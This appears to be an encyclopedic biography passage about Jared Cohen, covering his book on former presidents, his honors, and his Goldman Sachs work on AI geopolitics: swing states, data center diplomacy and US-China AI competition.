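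Cohen's seven examples run from Thomas Jefferson and John Quincy Adams in the early republic, through Grover Cleveland, William Howard Taft and Herbert Hoover, to Jimmy Carter and George W. Bush. Jefferson founded the University of Virginia and had it named on his gravestone, which does not mention his presidency. In 1921 Taft became chief justice, the job he had always wanted, and he held it for nearly nine years. Hoover left office deeply unpopular, then led relief efforts after the Second World War and helped reorganize the executive branch under Truman, a Democrat who became his friend.

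John Quincy Adams had the most striking second career. He lost the presidency at 61, entered the House of Representatives two years later, and became a leading opponent of slavery, though he had shown little interest in the issue before. In 1841 he argued the Amistad case before the Supreme Court, which freed a group of Africans who had taken over the ship carrying them into slavery. Cohen calls him "Washington's most influential abolitionist". That is generous, since Adams kept his distance from the organized abolition movement, but he did more against slavery in Congress than he had as president.

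Cleveland's story is closer to a warning, because he won the presidency back after four years out of office and his second term went much worse than his first. When the book appeared, he was the only president to have served nonconsecutive terms. Donald Trump became the second in January 2025.

The sharpest contrast is between the two most recent men, Carter and Bush. Carter lost the 1980 election and left office at 56. According to Cohen, he treated the rest of his life as an extension of his presidency. He took up human rights and humanitarian causes, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2002 and wrote 32 books. For Bush, "politics ended the day he left office". He took up painting and now has a studio at each of his three homes. He told Cohen he had no regrets about the Iraq war, and Cohen describes him as a man who is not introspective and does not try to reshape his legacy.

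George W. Bush and Jimmy Carter both became more popular after they left office. Kirkus Reviews (2024) credits Bush's withdrawal from politics for the rise in his approval rating, but Carter's rating also rose, even though he stayed involved in politics. The passage of time may explain much of both increases. The comparison supports Cohen's broader point that there is no single right way to leave power, and that a former president needs to find something he wants to do.

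According to the New York Journal of Books, Cohen picked the seven former presidents in *Life After Power* because each had decided for himself what to do next. The book can therefore describe how these men found a purpose, but it cannot show how often former presidents find one or what happens to those who do not.

Historians who reviewed *Life After Power* disagreed about its best chapters. Richard Norton Smith, a Hoover biographer who has run several presidential libraries, reviewed it for the Wall Street Journal. Book Marks' extracts from his review begin "Informative, if uneven". Smith thought some chapters read like anthologized history, but he admired the "humanizing touches" and singled out the portraits of Carter and especially Bush. The publisher's blurb also quotes him but omits "if uneven".

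David Garrow, who won a Pulitzer Prize for his biography of Martin Luther King Jr., preferred Adams. Garrow (2024), in *Exploits of the Ex-Presidents*, praised the range of Cohen's sources and called the book "richly rewarding". He also thought that Cohen struggled in some chapters to make his subjects' later lives seem notable, and that he said little about why he chose these men over Bill Clinton or Eisenhower. Garrow found Bush the strangest choice, although Bush was the only one Cohen could interview.

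Garrow's doubt about Bush deserves more weight than Smith's praise, because the chapter relies heavily on what Bush says about himself and Cohen had worked in his administration. Condoleezza Rice, who brought Cohen into the State Department, also endorsed the book. The portrait may still be accurate, but it is unlikely to be detached. Another reviewer, quoted by Book Marks, complained that Cohen's "determined nonpartisanship" sometimes contorted the book.

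Garrow has taught at several universities, but reviews of either book by working academic historians are hard to find. Most reviews came from newspapers and the book trade, whose readers are roughly the audience Cohen wrote for. Bova's interview for Entrepreneur, *The Job Is Finished, Now What?*, even presented *Life After Power* as a source of career lessons.

Cohen's first children's book, *Speaking of America*, followed on 10 September 2024, with illustrations by Vivian Shih. It presents 45 quotations from presidents. According to School Library Journal's review, Cohen explains the meaning and consequences of each president's words and adds an unusual fact about him. The entry on John Quincy Adams quotes his question "Am I gagged or am I not?", asked when the House was stopping debate on petitions against slavery. The reviewer called the approach fresh and recommended the book for grades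 four to eight.

### Honors and fellowships

Cohen's early honors mostly recognized his work in government. Devex, a news organization for the aid industry, named him one of its 40 development leaders under 40 in Washington, and described him that way on its 2010 page *Jared Cohen becomes first director of Google Ideas*.

In 2011 the Washington Post and the Center for Public Leadership at Harvard's Kennedy School named Cohen one of seven Top American Leaders. The selection committee considered more than a hundred finalists, according to Caltech, whose chemist Ahmed Zewail was also among the seven. The committee looked for people who had set a direction, achieved results and helped others to grow. Alliance magazine's commentary on the winners cited Cohen's request to Twitter during the 2009 Iranian protests and noted that it had violated official policy.

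His new job at Google Ideas also counted toward the award. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's journal, covered the ceremony and described a meeting where Google Ideas had brought together 84 former extremists from 40 countries to speak out against extremism. Cohen said nobody had organized such people before because it was risky. The article also credited him with understanding the power of social media in "spurring" the Iranian uprising, a word that overstates Twitter's role.

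Cohen's later awards were for his work at Google. In April 2013, Time magazine included him in its list of the 100 most influential people. Walter Isaacson, the biographer of Steve Jobs, wrote the entry, which appeared among the "Pioneers" and called Cohen an "idea man". HuffPost (2013) noted that the honor came just in time for the release of *The New Digital Age*. The book may have helped, but Cohen was on the list mainly as the head of Google Ideas. Isaacson later wrote a blurb for *Accidental Presidents*.

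Cohen was a distinguished visitor at the American Academy in Berlin in the fall of 2015, while he was still director of Google Ideas. In 2017, Fortune chose him and Yasmin Green together for its 40 Under 40 list. The entry, *Jared Cohen and Yasmin Green*, gives Jigsaw's work against censorship and false news as the reason, and mentions the Redirect Method.

Cohen has been an adjunct senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations for most of his career. The council appointed him in September 2010, days after he left the State Department, to work on counter-radicalization. It also lists him as an adviser to the National Counterterrorism Center and a member of the secretary of state's Foreign Affairs Policy Board, so he kept formal ties to the government after leaving it. His Goldman Sachs profile also lists an adjunct senior fellowship at the Center for a New American Security, which his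 co-author Richard Fontaine runs, and membership in the Trilateral Commission, a private forum for political and business leaders.

None of these honors was for the presidential histories, whose main public distinction is that both were New York Times bestsellers. Cohen's London Speaker Bureau biography lists a 2011 Tribeca Film Festival prize for the most influential article of the year and two Meritorious Honor Awards from the State Department, one under Rice and one under Clinton. This list is weaker evidence than an announcement from the festival or the department would be, because a speaker bureau has an interest in making its clients look distinguished, and this one gives the number of Top American Leaders in 2011 as six.

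## Goldman Sachs and the geopolitics of AI, 2022 to 2026

Goldman Sachs hired Cohen in July 2022 as a partner and president of global affairs, a new post. Seven months into the job, he said in the podcast *Navigating the new geopolitical and technology landscape* (Goldman Sachs, 2023) that the bank had created the post because geopolitical uncertainty was serious and likely to last. He said nearly every company he had met was affected to some extent, and that clients worried about their supply chains and about getting caught in disputes between governments they could not influence.

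The bank's chief executive, David Solomon, gave a similar reason. "Everywhere I go, people want to talk geopolitics", he told Cohen in January 2024, adding that this had not been true for most of his career. They were speaking at the bank's first Global Affairs Summit, which it held with the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, according to Goldman Sachs' *Geopolitical competition is sending more shockwaves through the global economy* (2024). The job also kept Cohen in contact with heads of state, including Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the president of Ukraine, whom he met in October 2022.

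Cohen and George Lee, a longtime technology banker at Goldman Sachs, ran a new unit, the Office of Applied Innovation, which advised clients on geopolitics and technology together. Cohen thought that business people knew a good deal about geopolitics from oddities they noticed in their supply chains, and that foreign policy experts had commercial knowledge they never used. The office tried to combine both kinds of knowledge to find what he called "geo commercial opportunities", business that nobody would notice without considering how geopolitics affects the world economy.

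The Goldman Sachs Global Institute grew out of this office in October 2023, with the same two heads and much the same purpose. It publishes papers, holds summits and advises clients. CNN's *How Goldman Sachs is navigating a more turbulent world* called it a geopolitical advisory unit, launched to profit from clients' appetite for information and opinions. On its *Global Institute* page, the bank promises "analysis and commercial opportunities".

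Cohen gave CNN two examples of the analysis. The first was a paper on critical minerals that set out who controls each part of the supply chain and led to the conclusion that governments would struggle to diversify, however much they wanted to. The second was the "credibility gap", the difference between what other countries expect a state to do and what it does. A state that falls short of expectations, or goes well beyond them, upsets everyone else's plans.

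In 2026, Cohen was still president of global affairs and co-head of the institute. His Goldman Sachs profile also lists him as a member of the bank's management committee.

### Geopolitical swing states

After the T-12, Cohen turned to countries that wanted to work with both the United States and China, first on the March 2023 podcast and then in a paper that May. *The rise of geopolitical swing states* defines them as relatively stable countries with their own global agendas, independent of Washington and Beijing, and the means to carry them out. They choose their partners issue by issue, which Cohen calls multi-alignment. Multi-aligned countries do business with both powers, unlike the non-aligned countries of the Cold War, which tried to stay out of both camps.

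He sorts them into four groups, which overlap:

- countries with an advantage in a critical part of a supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands in semiconductors, or Indonesia, with 22 per cent of the world's nickel reserves
- countries that can attract production as companies move it closer to their customers or to friendlier places, such as Mexico and Vietnam
- countries with a disproportionate amount of capital to invest abroad, such as the Gulf states, Norway and Singapore
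- developed economies whose leaders have a global vision of their own, such as Germany, France and South Korea

India is his main example. It has moved closer to the United States on defense and technology, but after Russia invaded Ukraine it raised its imports from Russia by almost 400 per cent, and much of the increase was discounted oil. Natural resources alone do not qualify a country. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has the world's largest cobalt deposits, but Cohen thinks conflict and corruption make it unlikely to gain influence from them in the medium term.

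The term comes from American elections, where either party can win a swing state. It fits India and Saudi Arabia well but Germany and Norway poorly, because the latter two belong to NATO, and a German chancellor who visits Beijing to promote trade is not close to changing sides. Cohen also left out the group that includes Germany when he described the idea on the podcast two months earlier. The category covers so many countries that it is little help in predicting how any one of them will behave. Cohen also leaves open whether swing states will make the international order more or less stable.

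The idea still spread quickly. Within about a week, The National's *For the world's swing countries, all geopolitics is local* (2023) discussed it in Abu Dhabi, the capital of one of the countries Cohen had described.

### The inter-AI years

A year after the release of ChatGPT, Cohen and Lee (2023) applied the idea to artificial intelligence in *The generative world order*. They called the period that had just begun the "inter-AI years", when governments and companies could still choose the rules and values that would govern AI. They expected this period to last "a few years at most", and then expected countries to settle into blocs and build their norms into the technology, which would make it much harder to change course.

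They described the United States and China as the two AI superpowers, with the United States ahead in generative AI. They said eight swing states would also matter: the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and India. Some have a company that other countries depend on. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures about 90 per cent of those chips. Others have money, talent or a large market.

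Cohen and Lee divided the risks of AI into three groups. Misuse covers misinformation, cyberattacks and instructions for making weapons. Unpredictability and bias come from systems whose workings people cannot inspect, and may lead to discrimination in policing, medicine or hiring. Existential risk is the possibility that AI improves itself very quickly and pursues goals that conflict with human values. They wrote that "many investors and experts" worry about this last risk, but did not say how likely it was.

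They were more definite about the proposed remedies. They thought comprehensive global governance was probably unrealistic because too many companies and countries were involved, each with strong reasons to get ahead of the others. For the same reasons they dismissed the "pause" in AI development that some experts had called for (they dated the call to 2022, but the well-known open letter appeared in March 2023). They also doubted that nuclear arms control was a good model, because companies lead AI research and sell the results cheaply to anyone. The number of nuclear powers has also grown, from three when the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 to probably nine now.

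The nuclear figures can support the opposite conclusion. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that his successors might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers, so a total of nine may be a sign that the controls did some good. The point about companies is stronger, since no government had to negotiate with private owners of the leading nuclear weapons.

Cohen and Lee preferred agreements among smaller groups of like-minded countries. They mentioned the G7's work on AI, a T-12, and an expert panel that would report on AI the way the UN's climate panel does on warming.

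They thought the extent to which anyone could govern AI depended on whether the largest models would keep outperforming smaller ones. If they did, only a few companies with enormous data centers could build them, and governments would know whom to regulate. If small, freely available models were good enough for most purposes, power would be less concentrated, but more people could misuse the technology, and restrictions on selling advanced chips to China would matter less. Their default assumption was that models would keep growing, and Cohen's next argument relied on it.

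### Data center diplomacy

In the autumn of 2024 Cohen called for "data center diplomacy" in a Foreign Policy essay, "The Next AI Debate Is About Geopolitics". Under this approach, the American government and American companies would jointly choose foreign partners for AI infrastructure. According to a summary he sent to clients, which the financial blog ZeroHedge reproduced in *Geopolitics Of AI Infrastructure Becomes Next Debate* (2024), this meant finding capable and trusted countries, pooling public and private money, and addressing security and privacy risks in advance.

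In Goldman Sachs' *How AI could impact geopolitics*, a podcast recorded in November 2024, Cohen argued that AI software has to run on hardware somewhere, so American leadership depends on building data centers as fast as demand grows. He did not see money as the obstacle, and put planned spending by the largest technology companies at up to $1.1 trillion. NBC Los Angeles' *Goldman Institute calls for 'data center diplomacy'* gave a Goldman figure of roughly $600 billion over three years.

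The first obstacle was space. About 3,000 of the world's 8,000 data centers were in the United States, and less than 3 per cent of their capacity was vacant. Most had also been designed for ordinary cloud computing. AI chips draw far more power in the same floor space, and Cohen said converting the old buildings was too expensive or not feasible.

Electricity was the harder problem. AI data centers need a steady supply, which solar and wind alone do not provide. The United States has plenty of natural gas and could build more nuclear plants, but local opposition and slow permitting make it hard to get power to new sites. Demand had been flat for two decades, and the grid was old. Cohen estimated that AI would require at least another 35 gigawatts. He concluded that the country needed an "overflow option" abroad and would have to choose a location within 12 to 18 months.

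He compared three possibilities and said none was really great. The first was to build in other democracies, such as Canada, the Nordic countries, Australia and France. They were politically reliable, but they had many of the same local disputes over power as the United States, and democracies had no record of building huge projects quickly enough. He feared that nothing might get built if the United States relied on them alone.

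The second was to go wherever steady power was cheap, such as Indonesia or Malaysia. Cohen thought these countries would very probably offer some of the capacity to China, which would defeat the purpose.

That left the Gulf states of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which had cheap energy, empty land, a great deal of capital and a record of building fast. Some Gulf states had already removed Chinese equipment under American pressure to get advanced chips. But all three were swing states whose largest trading partner was China, so nobody could be sure where they would stand in ten years. Cohen expected a mixture of democracies and Gulf states, with more weight on the Gulf under Donald Trump.

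Cohen answered the worry about China by arguing that Washington controlled the supply of chips. A Gulf state could not build the most advanced AI infrastructure without American approval, so for the time being it faced a "binary choice" between the two powers. This is a sensible point, but it limits his earlier theory, because it means that swing states could not move between the powers on the technology he considers most important.

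China's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program is a domestic plan to shift computing to the country's western provinces, but Cohen described it as a $6.1 billion effort to create data center hubs around the world.

Cohen's claim that democracies build too slowly is the weakest step in his argument, because he offered no figures for it. In his client summary, he gave evidence against this claim, noting that companies had recently announced projects worth tens of billions of dollars in Canada and that the Nordic countries had long been data center hubs.

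*The Compute Coalition*, a 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, argues for a coalition of democracies. The paper agrees with Cohen that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that time is short.

Cohen took it as given that democracies build slowly and that American planners had to work around this. Phillips-Robins and colleagues are more hopeful. They think democracies can still pull ahead, though only within a "narrow window", and they set out what governments should do in that time. If faster permits and grid connections save a year or two, the Gulf's main advantage shrinks, but the doubt about its loyalties in ten years remains. If democratic governments fail to speed up, Cohen's mixture looks better.

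Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* also starts from the shortage of capacity in the United States, but it focuses on the long-term risks of putting the most advanced systems in other countries. A host government controls the land, the power supply and the police, which matters much more for a center that trains a leading model than for one that answers routine customer queries.

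In his comparison, Cohen had asked whether the Gulf states would stay loyal but had said little about whether anyone might attack them. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, Goldman Sachs researchers wrote of "the largest energy supply disruption in history", with shipping through the Strait of Hormuz almost at a standstill and energy infrastructure in the region under attack. According to Goldman Sachs' *Navigating Tomorrow*, Cohen had spoken at the institute's 2025 summits of "two Middle Easts", one unstable and the other, mainly the Gulf, growing and modernizing, but the war showed that trouble in the first could easily spread to the second.

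### Instrumental capital and the AI races

Cohen published at least two more essays in Foreign Policy in 2025. "The AI Economy's Massive Vulnerability" had appeared by April. In December, Cohen and Lee (2025) wrote in *The New Wealth of Nations* about "instrumental capital", funds that a state directs both to earn a return and to increase its power. States do this through sovereign wealth funds, favored national companies and partnerships with private investors. Cohen and Lee argued that governments had become some of the world's most important investors as well as its regulators. Their argument extended the idea of the third group of swing states, the countries with capital to spare, into a general account of how states compete.

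TIME published Cohen's next essay on 18 February 2026, during the week of an international AI summit in New Delhi. *The Complicated Stakes of the AI Race Between the U.S. and China* argued that asking who will win the race is misleading because there are several. American companies mostly keep their best models closed, while Chinese companies release many of theirs for anyone to use, which makes the Chinese models attractive in poorer countries. The leading American laboratories are trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities. China is pursuing that too, but gives priority to putting AI into cars, robots and consumer products.

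He judged that the United States led overall, especially in chips, models and sales, but wrote that "leadership will often be partial and temporary". He cited estimates that China makes only 3 per cent as many leading-edge AI chips as the United States. China's great advantage was electricity, with a possible 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, about four times the output of all American nuclear plants. American projects, meanwhile, waited for power lines and permits. Neither country was self-sufficient, because an advanced Nvidia chip depends on a Taiwanese manufacturer, a Dutch machine, and German and Japanese parts.

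This is more careful than most writing about an AI race, but the ending is less helpful. Cohen urged democracies to compete together "in every race", which does not help a government with limited money and electricity decide where to begin. He asked what the tradeoffs were but said little about them. He did not mention the existential risk that he and Lee had listed in 2023, or discuss whether racing makes AI more dangerous. He also wrote that "these are still early days", more than two years after predicting that the inter-AI years would last a few years at most, so either the window is longer than he and Lee thought or it is now closing.

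In December 2026 Goldman Sachs issued a report on "AI swing states". PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Could Give Small Nations More Influence* (2026) summarizes the report's main claim that countries supplying the technology, energy and customers for AI could gain influence. The vocabulary is Cohen's, but the press coverage credits the bank without naming him as an author, so the report is not reliable evidence of his own views.

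*高盛报告：AI繁荣有望催生新型地缘政治权力玩家* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, lists the four groups of countries. South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan are industrial gatekeepers because they control steps in making chips. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Australia build capacity with their capital, energy and infrastructure. The United Kingdom, France, Canada and Israel have the research talent. India, Brazil and Indonesia have very large markets, which matter because customers have to pay for the investment.

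The report cautions that these countries have only a short time to turn the world's dependence on them into lasting influence. If financing for AI becomes scarce, those with sovereign wealth funds will gain bargaining power, but if demand disappoints, they may end up subsidizing idle data centers. Economic leverage also may not bring political independence, which is close to what Cohen said in 2024 about the Gulf and American chips. Countries with nothing to offer risk becoming "AI deserts". High-income countries have 77 per cent of the world's data center capacity, and low-income countries have less than 0.1 per cent.

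### The bank's interests

Goldman Sachs earns money when companies and governments raise capital and make deals, so it stands to gain from much of what Cohen recommends. Axios' *Goldman bankers say the next AI boom is in the physical economy* (2026) reported that the bank expects about $7.6 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure worldwide between 2026 and 2031. The bank also expects the next wave of deals to come from using AI in factories, mines and utilities. In Goldman Sachs' *Harnessing AI for the Real Economy*, its investment bankers tell clients about new ways to finance AI infrastructure.

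The institute and the deal-making side of the bank also work together. *AI Will Define the Next Era* (Samtani and Lee, 2025) urges India, one of the countries Cohen calls swing states, to adopt a credible AI strategy. Lee is Cohen's co-head, and Gunjan Samtani is co-chairman of Goldman Sachs in India.

None of this shows that a particular deal shaped Cohen's advice, and he was open about the Gulf's political risks. The interest matters most where he relies on his own judgment, as when he said that democracies build too slowly and the Gulf builds fast. Outsiders can more easily check his figures for vacancy rates and power demand.

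The Goldman Sachs Global Institute has also sponsored Foreign Policy, a magazine that publishes Cohen. *The Geopolitics of AI*, an April 2025 episode of the magazine's interview program, was part of a series "brought to you by" the institute, and the suggested reading began with two of Cohen's essays.
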